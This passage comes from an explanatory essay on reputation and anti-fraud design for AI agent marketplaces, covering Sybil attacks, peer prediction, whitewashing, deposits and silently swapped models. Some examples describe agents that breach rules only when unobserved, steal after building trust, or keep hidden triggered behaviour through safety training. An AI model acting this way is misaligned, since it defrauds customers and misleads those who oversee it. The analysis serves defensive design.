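A limit on each rater's influence would curb the most blatant repetition, such as the wallet on Base that rated the same agent 1,181 times. But an operator can easily switch to 1,181 wallets, so the limit has to apply to the principal behind them, who must first be identified. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. An open registry can either accept such an authority, such as a company that checks business records, or rely on clues such as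 shared funding. Even perfect identity checks would not stop two genuine companies from praising each other, since each is entitled to its own rating.

Raters could also put up a deposit and lose it if an arbiter finds that they lied. Suppose a competitor would gain $50 from a false complaint, and the translation agent has a 20% chance of proving it false. The deposit must be at least $50 / 0.2 = $250 to remove the expected gain. Few customers would risk $250 to review a $30 translation. If the arbiter wrongly ruled against honest critics 5% of the time, a truthful complaint would cost $12.50 on average, and many unhappy customers would say nothing. Deposits seem better suited to professional auditors, who rate many agents and can earn enough to cover the risk.

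Deposits are also harder to design when one party has many identities. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies networks in which the parties that help run a blockchain take on additional services and can lose their deposits for misconduct. An attacker with several identities can use all of them in the misconduct or only some. The paper proves that no slashing rule, meaning a rule for taking deposits as a penalty, can prevent both kinds of attack. The proof does not apply directly to marketplace raters, who do a different job, but it is a reason to be wary of any rule that judges each identity's deposit separately.

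### A mathematical limit

Better formulas cannot remove the problem entirely. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that fake identities can defeat every score in a very broad class. Their result treats a market as a network, with a link from each rater to each member it has rated, and rests on three assumptions:

- The score is symmetric. It depends only on the pattern of ratings, so nobody has a special status, and swapping two members' names would simply swap their scores.
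- The score is not trivial, which rules out a system that gives everyone the same number.
- An attacker can create identities and decide whom they rate, but cannot change the ratings that other people give.

Under these assumptions, no score can guarantee that an attacker will stay below everyone who ranked above it before the attack. Tang (2008) sketches the proof in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*. Suppose the translation agent ranks below a competitor. Its operator creates a fake double of every other member of the market and copies all of their ratings. The translation agent now sits between two identical halves, one real and one fake. Because the competitor's position matches its double's, a symmetric score must rank them equally. If both still rank above the translation agent, the operator owns a double that ranks level with the competitor; otherwise,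 the translation agent itself has caught up.

Copying a market with 4,000 ratings would cost about $11 in rating fees on Base, plus registration costs for the fake members. An attacker may not need to copy a whole market, because according to Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, the result holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

The theorem does not show that every attack is profitable, and a marketplace can avoid its result by dropping one of the assumptions. Identity checks make fake members expensive or impossible to create. EigenTrust breaks the symmetry by giving a few chosen agents trust at the start. The theorem does not cover such systems, but that does not make them safe. A marketplace can also calculate a separate score from each hirer's point of view, so that strangers' praise counts only if a chain of trust connects them to the hirer.

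Maximum flow is one way to calculate a personal score. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent trusts a law firm's agent up to 5 units, and the law firm's agent trusts the translation agent up to 2. If there is no other route, at most 2 units of trust can flow from the purchasing agent to the translation agent, so the translation agent's score is 2. The operator can add a thousand fake customers that trust the translation agent without limit, but the score stays at 2 because the purchasing agent's trust can reach the fake customers only through the translation agent.

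This method still has two weaknesses. First, Tang explains that an agent that cannot raise its own score may be able to lower someone else's, for example by withdrawing a good rating that a competitor's score depended on. Second, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that fakes can exploit the trust they inherit, because each can have a modest score while their combined score grows without limit. If a score of 2 were enough to get a $10 trial job, a thousand fakes could collect $10,000.

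The limit should therefore apply to the whole group. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments between AI agents, relies on the fact that fake identities cannot increase the total capacity that honest agents extend to an attacker's part of the network. If the thousand fakes had to share the 2 units of trust instead of each using the full amount, together they could obtain no more than the translation agent could alone.

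PathRank, which Loiseau also describes, ranks agents by the shortest path of trust from the hirer. An agent cannot improve its rank by creating fake identities. Withdrawing a rating does not help either, because anyone whose shortest path runs through the agent already ranks below it. But PathRank ignores most of the evidence because it looks only at the shortest path. An agent with one recommendation from a close partner could outrank an agent with hundreds of satisfied customers slightly further away. Tang found more generally that systems that were harder to manipulate tended to use less of the available information.

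Personal scores are also a poor basis for automatic restrictions. The furniture maker can refuse any agent whose score is too low in its own view, but a marketplace cannot suspend an agent for everyone when each customer sees a different score. To apply a single threshold, the marketplace has to verify identities or choose in advance whose ratings to trust.

### Paying raters for the truth

The defences described so far make lying harder or more expensive. Peer prediction instead rewards honest reports, even when nobody can check them directly. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) designed it for matters such as product quality, where the only evidence may be other customers' reports.

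Simply paying customers to agree with one another would not work. Suppose half of all translation agents are good and half are poor, and that customers are satisfied with 85% of a good agent's jobs and 45% of a poor agent's. A customer who receives a bad translation will suspect that the agent is poor, but should still expect a 54% chance that the agent's next customer will be satisfied. If the marketplace paid for agreement, this customer would expect to earn more by reporting that the translation was good.

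Peer prediction adjusts customers' pay for reports to account for what everyone already expected. The marketplace uses each customer's report to update its forecast of what the next customer will say, then pays the earlier customer according to how accurate that forecast was. In one version, the earlier customer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next customer's actual report. These scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

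| First customer's report | Forecast chance that the next report is good | Score if the next report is good | Score if the next report is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 54% | −0.62 | −0.77 |
| Good | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |

The dissatisfied customer believes that the next report has a 54% chance of being good. An honest report therefore has an expected score of

0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.77) = −0.69

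A false report of good work has an expected score of −0.75, so customers can expect a higher score for reporting honestly. They don't need to do this arithmetic if they trust the marketplace to do it correctly. The marketplace can convert the scores into money or discounts, and add a fixed amount so that nobody has to pay for leaving a rating. These rewards would also give customers a reason to leave ratings, which would help the many agents with little feedback.

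The method works well for customers who are mildly biased or can't be bothered to be accurate, but it is expensive to use against bribes. Miller and colleagues show that a marketplace can outweigh a rater's other interests by increasing the payments. In this example, an honest report is worth only about 0.06 points more than a lie, so offsetting a €60 bribe would take roughly €1,000 a point. A satisfied customer who reported honestly would then receive about €900 less if the next customer was unhappy.

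Peer prediction is weakest against raters who collude. Honesty is the best choice only for a customer who expects the others to be honest. Loiseau notes two other stable outcomes, in which everyone reports good work or everyone reports bad work regardless of what happened. If all customers reported good work, each would score −0.34 every time, while an honest and satisfied customer can expect only −0.60. Colluders could therefore earn more than honest customers, and an operator with fifty fake accounts could collect the marketplace's payments for praising its own agent.

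In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings look for payment rules that resist collusion among raters. But any scheme that compares reports needs some honest ones. On ERC-8004, most rated agents have only one rater, and when an agent has several, one operator may control them all. A marketplace could occasionally commission its own expert review and compare ratings against it, so that colluders would not know which of their ratings it would check.

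The method also assumes that quality stays the same from one customer to the next. Miller and colleagues warn that sellers who deliberately vary their service could break the link between one customer's experience and another's. A translation agent that did careful work for well-known raters and sloppy work for everyone else would make honest reports look inaccurate.

### When every rating is honest

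An agent can also build a misleading record without any false reports. Suppose two translation agents both succeed on 98% of menus and 70% of contracts. One completes 90 menus and 10 contracts, while the other completes 10 menus and 90 contracts. Their overall success rates are 95% and 73%, although a customer with a contract has no reason to prefer either one.

The separate records for each type of job described earlier solve this problem, but an agent can still choose the easiest contracts within a type. If it can read each document before accepting the job, it can turn down the badly scanned and ambiguous ones. The marketplace could show what share of the jobs offered to an agent it accepted, so that customers can distinguish a translator that accepts every job and succeeds on 95% of them from one that accepts only a quarter and succeeds on 95% of those. The marketplace should not treat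 refusals as failures, because that would push agents into work they cannot do. Assigning a few jobs at random among qualified agents that have agreed to take part would give a fairer comparison.

The unannounced inspections suggested earlier can catch agents that behave well only when observed. Suppose the translation agent sends 20% of ordinary contracts to a forbidden outside service but never does so during an announced audit. If the marketplace checks the logs for 30 randomly chosen delivered contracts, the sample has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.8^30) of including at least one breach. This works only if the breach leaves a trace in the logs. If the operator copies the finished contract from its own server a week later, neither the audit nor the customer's rating will show it.

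## When does it pay an agent to cheat and start again under a new name?

An operator can also earn a good reputation honestly and then use it to cheat many customers at once. Suppose the translation agent serves its customers well for a year, then takes payment for ten large contracts and delivers none of them. Every customer leaves a truthful complaint, but by then the operator has dropped the name and registered another. This kind of whitewashing pays if the theft is worth more than the income the operator loses by becoming a newcomer again.

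### What a fresh start costs

Suppose an established agent earns €10 in each period, while a newcomer earns €4 in each of its first 20 periods and €10 after that. The operator values €1 in the next period at 98 cents today, partly because the business might end before then. This 0.98 is called the discount factor. By restarting, the operator gives up €6 a period for 20 periods, which is worth

6 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁹) = 6 × 16.6 ≈ €100

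The threat of losing a good name deters an operator only from thefts worth less than the income it couldn't recover under a new name. Here the good name brings in future income worth 10 / (1 − 0.98) = €500, but the operator can still earn all but about €100 of that after starting again, so any theft of more than about €100 pays.

| After the theft | Income the operator loses |
|---|---|
| The new name catches up in 2 periods | €12 |
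| The new name catches up in 20 periods | €100 |
| The new name catches up in 100 periods | €260 |
| The new name never catches up | €300 |
| The operator can never return | €500 |

An operator can move up this table by buying fake ratings for the new name, or by running a second agent honestly for a few months before the first one steals. It can also buy an established identity, which ERC-8004 allows. In the 20-period example, an operator should be willing to pay up to €100 for one. If identities sell for less, the cost of restarting falls to that price.

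Restarting also costs an impatient operator less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 20-period restart costs only €53, and an operator that already plans to leave the market loses nothing by cheating first.

### Why honest newcomers pay for the cheats

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how much cooperation a market can sustain when new names are free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and can see the full history of each other's current name. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. In every period, some players leave permanently and the same number of new players join.

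If names are permanent, everyone can safely cooperate with newcomers. Players punish anyone who cheated in the previous period, so a cheater gains 1 point now but loses about 2 in the next period. If players can change names for free, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment.

Newcomers must therefore do worse than players with clean records. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. If a tenth of the players leave in each period and nobody makes mistakes, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer then earns 1.11 points less than an established player on average. A player who cheats has a 90% chance of still being in the market to take this loss, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 point, which cancels the gain from cheating.

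Honest newcomers are penalized too. Each loses about 1.05 points on arrival and gets back about 0.53 by cheating later newcomers, so over an average stay of ten periods a player earns 9.47 points instead of 10. In real markets the penalty is usually less crude. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and collectible card traders with no record may have to send their cards first.

How much the market loses depends on turnover. It loses about 1% of its possible value if 2% of players leave in each period, 5% if 10% leave, and 11% if 20% leave. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern in their model of file-sharing networks, where penalizing all newcomers did serious damage only when turnover was high. Markets for AI agents could easily have high turnover, because an operator can launch or retire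 an agent in minutes.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than paying dues. Established players must do enough better than newcomers to deter cheating, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Distrusting newcomers only after a period in which somebody appeared to cheat would rarely spare them, because if 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one period in 23,000 will pass without an apparent cheat.

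Friedman and Resnick propose identifiers that their owners cannot replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person only one per market. It doesn't need to know which identifier belongs to whom, because a cryptographic method called a blind signature lets it sign an identifier without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. People can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do, so honest players have a reason to choose permanent identifiers. Everyone can then trust real newcomers from the first day.

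For AI agents, the limit would have to be one identifier per principal, since a company can copy an agent in seconds and may have good reasons to run hundreds. ERC-8004 does not provide such a limit. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) points out that a registry entry shows that somebody created an identity, not that the identity has a distinct operator.

### Do people restart when they can?

*Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) reports an experiment on this problem with 288 students. In each round, a buyer could send a seller up to 10 points, which were tripled before the seller received them. The seller decided how much to return, and the buyer then rated the seller. Sellers kept their ratings permanently in one version of the experiment, while in another they could erase them before any round and appear as new. New participants joined during the experiment,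 so buyers could not tell a real newcomer from a seller who had erased their ratings.

| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return | 61% | 36% | 16% |

Buyers sent nothing in 15% of rounds when sellers could erase their ratings, compared with 8% when they could not. Ratings that sellers could erase still seemed better than none, although the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that erasing did harm.

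Sellers erased their ratings deliberately. Of those with one more negative than positive rating, 86% erased their record. Sellers with that rating received 3.29 points on average, while apparent newcomers received 4.88. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers fare so badly that nobody gains by switching names, but these buyers treated newcomers too generously to prevent it from paying. Sellers who exploited buyers earned more than those who shared fairly only when ratings could be erased, not when they were permanent.

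Evidence from real markets is less direct, because researchers can rarely see who is behind a new account. Cabral and Hortacsu predicted that eBay sellers with worse records would leave more often and might return under new names. Their data support the prediction about leaving.

### A better reputation gives an agent more to steal

Customers entrust more money to agents with better records, so those agents can steal more. The first example left this out, but *Tempting the Agent* includes it in a model of an agent that decides in every period whether to work honestly or steal.

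In this model, an agent's business depends on its score, F, and the maturity of its record, M, which gives the most weight to recent evidence. In the numerical analysis, the value of the work clients give an agent is proportional to √(F × M). An agent with a score of 0.9 would receive 28% of the maximum value at a maturity of 0.09, and 85% at a maturity of 0.8.

An honest agent earns a fee f on each euro of volume v and spends c on effort, which improves its future score. A thief takes a share θ of the volume, pays a restart cost R, and begins the next period with a poor reputation. The agent stays honest if

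f × v − c + β × V(old) ≥ θ × v − R + β × V(new)

Here β is the discount factor, V(old) is the value of the agent's future if it keeps its reputation, and V(new) is the value of its future after the theft. A better reputation raises V(old), which is the usual reason to behave, but it also raises v and therefore the sum the agent can steal.

Gatta and colleagues show which effect is stronger in a simplified case, where reputations change so slowly that an agent's volume stays almost constant. Each euro of volume brings an honest agent f per period, worth f / (1 − β) in total. If that is less than θ, an extra euro of volume increases what the agent can gain by stealing more than it increases the value of staying honest.

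Their main example has a fee of 6% and lets a thief take 70%. With β = 0.9, earning 6 cents per euro of volume in every period is worth 60 cents, less than the 70 cents from theft, so the temptation to cheat grows with reputation. With β = 0.95, the fees are worth €1.20, and the temptation shrinks. The table applies the simplified case to a market with a maximum volume of €10,000, using β = 0.9. Restarting costs €500 and leaves the agent with a volume of €100. The table sets the cost of effort to zero because it would not noticeably change the reputation.

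| Volume entrusted to the agent | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €600 | €254 |
| €4,000 | €2,400 | €2,354 |
| €5,000 | €3,000 | €3,054 |
| €10,000 | €6,000 | €6,554 |

The agent stays honest until its volume reaches about €4,460, after which theft pays. Customers in this market should therefore worry most about the most trusted agents. With β = 0.95, theft would not pay at any volume in the table. The example shows that whether theft pays depends heavily on the operator's patience, but its values are illustrative, so it doesn't indicate how many real agents face such a temptation.

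Gatta and colleagues then solved the full model numerically, with reputations that change over time, and measured the share of all combinations of F and M in which theft was the best choice. That share generally fell as agents became more patient or put up larger deposits. When each period's feedback carried only 0.1% of the weight in the score, the simplified case predicted almost exactly where theft became the best choice. The prediction became less accurate as the weight rose to 20%, and a higher reputation no longer always increased the temptation to steal.

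The numerical results also show that an agent may not need a new name. Suppose an agent has a score of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.8, and each period's feedback has a weight of 10%. If the system records a theft as a feedback score of zero, the agent's score drops to 0.81 and its record keeps growing. Its volume falls from about €8,500 to €8,100, whereas under a new name it would fall to €100. Theft generally paid in fewer cases when the agent had to start over afterwards. An operator will choose whichever option costs it less, so a marketplace has to both suspend the old name and make new ones expensive or slow to build.

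### What a deposit changes

Suppose the agent must lock up a share k of its volume as a deposit, which it loses if it steals. Each euro locked up costs the agent a in every period, because it could have earned a return elsewhere. The condition for honesty becomes

(f − a × k) × v − c + β × V(old) ≥ (θ − k) × v − R + β × V(new)

The deposit reduces what the thief keeps, but it also reduces what the honest agent earns. In the example above, with a holding cost of 3% per period, a 5% deposit raises the volume at which theft becomes profitable from €4,460 to about €6,900. A deposit of about 8% makes theft unprofitable even at €10,000.

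These deposits can be small because the agent also stands to lose its future income. If a new name were as good as the old one from the first day, the deposit would have to be about 61%. The 8% figure is a minimum for this example because it assumes that a new name never catches up. Anything that makes it faster to rebuild a reputation, such as fake ratings, raises the required deposit towards 61%. Both figures assume that every thief loses the deposit. If an arbiter could prove only half of all thefts, the 8% deposit would have to rise to about 27%, and the 61% deposit to about 126%, which is more than the agent's whole volume. The smaller deposit more than triples because the expected penalty per euro halves, while the cost of holding each euro in every future period stays the same.

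A marketplace that demands a very large deposit to be safe can make honest agents less careful. Better work raises an agent's score and brings in more business, but each extra euro of business requires a larger deposit. A 61% deposit cuts the translation agent's margin from 6 cents per euro of volume to 4.2 cents, so its operator has less reason to pay for a second round of proofreading. Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that always stay honest, a larger deposit never increases effort and can reduce it. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft.

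An agent also tends to put in less effort as its score rises, because it has less to gain from raising the score further. The agent with the highest score may therefore not be the one trying the hardest. Effort tends to increase as an agent's record grows longer, because a better score attracts more business when a long record supports it.

Deposits that are expensive to hold can make theft more tempting. With β = 0.95 and a holding cost of 7.5% per period, keeping €1 locked up indefinitely costs 0.075 / 0.05 = €1.50. A thief loses the €1 but avoids the €1.50 holding cost, so raising the deposit can bring an agent with a large volume closer to stealing. In the simplified case, this never makes an honest agent steal, because of the assumption that honest work remains profitable after the holding cost. Gatta and colleagues warn that the result could change if the deposit cost more to hold than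 the agent earned in fees. Paying interest on deposits would mostly avoid the problem.

### Who bears the cost

Every defence against whitewashing also costs honest agents something, but the burden falls on different agents.

| Defence | Honest parties that pay the most | What a cheat can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Agents with little money | Steal more than the deposit, or leave no proof |
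| Entry fee | Agents that earn little or stay briefly | Recover the fee through a larger theft |
| Slowly rising limits | Newcomers, and clients that want to give them large jobs | Wait for a high limit, then steal |
| Verified principal | Principals that need privacy or lack documents | Use a shell company or a borrowed identity |

An entry fee's advantage over a deposit is that nobody has to decide who is guilty. But the same fee rarely suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, the fee would have to be about 111 points to stop the wealthy from cheating and restarting. A poor player would never join at that price, because they can expect to earn only about 10 points in total.

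*AgentValve* ties the entry fee to the amount at risk. A new agent that pays a non-refundable €50 can at first accept no more than €50 in payments at a time. A thousand fake agents could steal €50,000 in total, but would have paid €50,000 in fees. The limit grows as satisfied customers report on work they paid for, so an agent that has done €5,000 of good work could steal roughly that much on top of the original €50. This keeps losses within a known limit, but does not stop a patient agent from building up trust and then stealing.

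Slowly rising limits require neither cash nor documents, but Friedman and Resnick consider them less efficient than dues because the business that newcomers lose doesn't benefit anybody else. Permanent caps are costly for established agents too. In the example with β = 0.9, capping an agent's total volume at €4,400 would make theft unprofitable without a deposit, but the largest agent would lose more than half of its business. An 8% deposit would cost that agent only €24 of the €600 it earns in fees each period, if it had €800 to lock up.

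Verifying principals makes reputation a stronger deterrent. In the first example, an operator that cheats loses about €100 in future income if it can restart under a new name, but €500 if the marketplace can recognize and permanently exclude it. An honest company pays for the check once instead of tying up money in every deal. The operator must give up some privacy, though blind signatures could hide its identity from customers.

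A marketplace could let operators choose among these burdens. A student testing a first agent could accept a low limit, an operator that needed privacy could put up a deposit, and an established translation firm could verify its identity and start with larger contracts.

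## Can a reputation describe an agent whose parts can be swapped?

Suppose the translation agent has succeeded in 190 of its first 200 contracts, which gives it a beta score of 0.95. Its operator then moves it to a cheaper model, rewrites its instructions, replaces its dictionary tool and clears its notes on past customers, but its name, wallet address and score stay the same. The score now summarises the work of a combination of parts that no longer exists, and it is useful for the next job only so far as the new combination behaves like the old one.

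Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge. Many agents request their model by name from a provider over the internet. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine such providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list showing which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently pointed to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. None of the nine published enough information for an outsider to check that the model answering requests was the one in the provider's safety evaluations.

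*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes from outside. The researchers repeatedly send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to possible first words of its answer. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages from two dates. If randomly shuffling the results between the dates rarely produces as large a gap, something has probably changed. They tested 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. On average, each service hosted by Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year, and each one hosted by Chutes about 0.8 times. The method can't show whether a change made translations worse, and a detected change may have been only a change of hardware.

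Even a dated version of a model may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that one dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in the same experiment in May and June 2026, and attributes this to an unannounced update. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and all eight June runs gave exactly zero, which a fault in the test software could also explain.

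An update can also affect an agent's performance on some jobs and not others. In a small manual comparison of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login code stayed stable between versions, while tasks that required structured data often broke. The translation agent's record on menus might therefore still be accurate after an update that makes its record on contracts misleading.

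### The case against reputations for agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot work for language model agents as they exist today. This is a much harder line than Hu and Rong took in 2025, when they gave reputation a supporting role alongside five other mechanisms. The new argument starts from eight conditions that a reputation system needs, and names four features of agents that undermine them:

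- An agent is an assembly of parts. Its model, instructions, tools and memory can each change separately, so nothing settles whether it is still the same agent.
- Its character is a role that the operator can rewrite. In one study that the paper cites, giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic.
- Its memory is detachable. Doing a job leaves the model itself unchanged, and the operator can wipe or edit any notes that the agent keeps.
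- It is easy to copy, replace and discard.

| Conditions that reputation needs | Features that undermine them |
|---|---|
| A lasting identity, and a high cost of replacing it | Swappable parts, easy copying |
| Past conduct that predicts future conduct, repeated dealings with the same party, and conduct that others can observe | Swappable parts, changeable character |
| Memory of past dealings, sensitivity to sanctions, and onlookers that learn from them | Detachable memory, easy copying |

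To show why punishment fails, Hu and colleagues imagine writing into an agent's working text that it has been in jail for misconduct. The agent might express remorse and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears the text. They also argue that punishment fails to serve four of its traditional purposes. A threat cannot deter an agent that carries no expectations from one session to the next, and retribution makes no sense if the agent cannot suffer. Removing the agent from the market achieves little when its operator can start an identical copy in seconds. Rehabilitation fails because the agent doesn't learn from experience, and retraining is something its developer does to it.

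The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states, with gaps in memory. Courts have never settled whether to hold each personality responsible, treat the personalities as symptoms, or hold the whole person responsible. Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case because agents don't even share a body. They answer the objection that the analogy trivialises patients' suffering by saying that they are comparing problems of governance, not experiences. The analogy helps more with blame than with reputation, because a court has to decide who deserves punishment, while the furniture maker only needs to predict how the next translation will go.

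Hu and colleagues would replace ratings and punishment with constraints set in advance. Cryptography would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration. Software would compare the agent's actions with a declared specification in real time and restrict or stop the agent as soon as it deviated.

### A forecast does not need a stable self

A kettle can't respond to its reviews, but they still help customers because the next kettle from the factory will be much like the last. Hu and colleagues consider the objection that marketplace reviews work, and reply that manufacturers are liable for defects and that products are physically stable. By appealing to stability, they concede that a rating can be predictive even if the rated thing doesn't care about it, provided the thing changes slowly enough.

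How quickly an old record goes out of date depends on how often the agent changes. Suppose the translation agent succeeds 95% of the time, changes arrive at random, and each change replaces it with an average agent that succeeds 75% of the time. An estimate of its success rate after t years should then give the old 95% a weight of e^(−ct), where c is the number of changes a year, and give the 75% average the remaining weight.

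| Changes per year | Expected success after 3 months | Expected success after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 91% | 84% |
| 2.2 | 87% | 77% |
| 12 | 76% | 75% |

The first two rows use the rates for Chutes and Fireworks, and the third describes an operator who rebuilds the agent every month. A customer can learn a lot from an old score in the first row and almost nothing in the third. The calculation overstates the effect of each change, because most updates preserve some of an agent's ability, but it leaves out most changes that operators make themselves. Measuring how well deployed agents' past results predict later ones would settle the question. Hu and colleagues don't measure this, though they cite studies of drifting personas and silent updates.

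They also answer three objections about stability. They say safer models would have steadier characters but would still have swappable parts. Agents that learned continually would remember more, but their behaviour would shift more often. Human identity is fluid too, but nobody can copy a person or reset them to an earlier state. These replies show that no single improvement would restore all eight conditions. However, forecasting doesn't require all eight, and it doesn't need sensitivity to sanctions at all.

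Past results are a poor guide to an agent that behaves well until a particular trigger appears. Hu and colleagues point to experiments in which models kept such hidden behaviour even after safety training. Constraints protect better against these agents, because they can block a forbidden transfer the first time an agent attempts it. But constraints don't show how good a translation is, and even Hu and colleagues keep a role for ratings. They want any change of configuration to lead to a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation, which would be pointless if a reputation had no value between changes.

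### Who responds to a penalty?

Hu and colleagues believe that deterrence requires feeling, and cite brain research in which social exclusion activated a region also involved in physical pain. But Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that incentives can work on any system that pursues goals and adjusts to negative consequences, whether or not it is conscious. The earlier experiments, in which fines reduced collusion between AI agents, fit this view, although those agents also received advice. If the marketplace shows an agent its current status and the penalties before every job, the agent's forgetfulness matters less.

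The operator can respond to bad ratings even when the agent doesn't. If switching to a cheaper model saves the operator €1,000 a month but the resulting bad ratings lose it €1,500 a month in profit, it has a good reason to switch back.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works when somebody identifiable can bear the consequences, but they expect such cases to become rarer. As agents hire other agents, the person at the start of the chain may take the blame for decisions they could neither see nor control. Some agents may have no principal, such as abandoned ones that keep running or ones that earn enough to pay for their own computing. A marketplace can refuse to admit agents without a principal, but an open registry can't, and Gatta and colleagues show why reputation only weakly disciplines agents there. Long chains are a harder problem, because requiring a principal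 does not give that principal control over the agents further down the chain.

Arbel and colleagues make a similar point about companies. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, they argue, it would be perverse to punish only Wal-Mart, which often could not have foreseen or prevented it. They therefore want the law to apply to AI agents directly as well as to their principals. Their proposed "A-corp" is a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold money and computing power, and only actions carrying its digital certificate would count as its own. The AI systems in charge would need those resources for their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid fines and to share control only with systems they could rely on. An A-corp could build a reputation as a company does, whichever models it used. The proposal is untested, and it assumes that the systems in charge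 plan far enough ahead to protect the A-corp's assets.

The developer of the underlying model may be the only party able to fix a fault, but one operator's bad ratings barely affect the developer. A marketplace could record failures by model as well as by agent. If a flaw caused three failures in each of 400 agents, no single agent's record would look alarming, but the model's record would show 1,200 failures. Hu and colleagues cite an index in which most listed agents relied on three families of models, so records by model could influence many buyers.

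Companies are an obvious counterexample to the argument, because a firm can replace its entire staff over twenty years and keep a meaningful reputation. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation rests on people, since shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. But an agent's owner can also have money at stake, so the comparison is fair for deterrence. It is weaker for prediction, because a translation firm that loses one employee keeps the others, along with its checklists and habits, whereas an operator can keep an agent's name and, within a minute, replace the model, the instructions and everything else that produces its translations.

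### Tying the record to an owner or a version

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how to link an agent to a legally recognised person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. The link doesn't have to be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, for example for a legal claim. A record under the name of that person or company survives every change of model, so they still have a reputation to lose. But the record is a poor guide to an agent's skill, since a firm with an excellent Korean translation agent could launch a bad Finnish one.

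A record tied to the configuration is better evidence of skill, if somebody can check which configuration is running. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with the approved versions before the model runs, and refuses any mismatch. It checks the instructions using a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The design exists only as a simulation. It checks each request once, on entry to the network, so it could miss a later swap.

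*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ties an agent's record to both its software and its user. It builds the agent's identifier from a hash of its program, a hash of its settings and its user's verified identity. The agent can then prove, without revealing its code, that it is running the registered program. But if the program calls a model on another company's computers, the proof shows only which server sent the answer, so that company could replace the model without the proof revealing the change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also combines a technical fingerprint with a liable principal, and adds a fingerprint of the agent's behaviour.

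Another way to catch a substitute is to rerun old tasks and compare the outputs. In tests reported in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a different model's output passed the comparison at most 2% of the time. If the checks are independent, a substitute would pass three of them at most about eight times in a million (0.02³). The method requires a model that gives nearly the same output every time, so the variation that Chauvin and colleagues found in commercial services could make honest agents fail.

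Hu and colleagues object that identifiers for AI agents name only the container, like the name on a ship whose planks have been replaced. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) partly avoids this problem by proposing identifiers with one part for the system and another for the individual copy. The system part changes whenever the underlying model does, so a model that receives extra training gets a new identifier linked to the old one. This only works if somebody reports the change. Chan, Kolt and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model and its safety testing.

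A marketplace could record rule breaches under the principal and success rates under the configuration. If the translation agent leaked a contract, the leak would stay on its operator's record even after the operator changed the model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single score with a portfolio of signed credentials for particular contexts. Each credential could also include the agent version it describes.

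### How much of a record should survive an update?

Suppose a translation agent has succeeded at 190 of 200 jobs. Its marketplace ties the agent's record to a hash of its code and instructions, and starts a new record whenever the hash changes. When the operator corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions, the agent loses its whole record. Its score drops from 0.95 to 0.5, and the marketplace suspends it for scoring below 0.6.

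The Porto operator changes nothing, but its code requests the model by a general name, and the provider starts serving a weaker model under that name. The switch changes neither the hash nor the score. If the agent now succeeds 60% of the time, it will do about 147 more jobs before its score falls below 0.8, and about 59 of them will fail.

A hash shows whether a file has changed, but customers need to know whether the translations have. *RADE* (2026) measures the difference between two versions by giving both the same requests:

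D = share of test requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes

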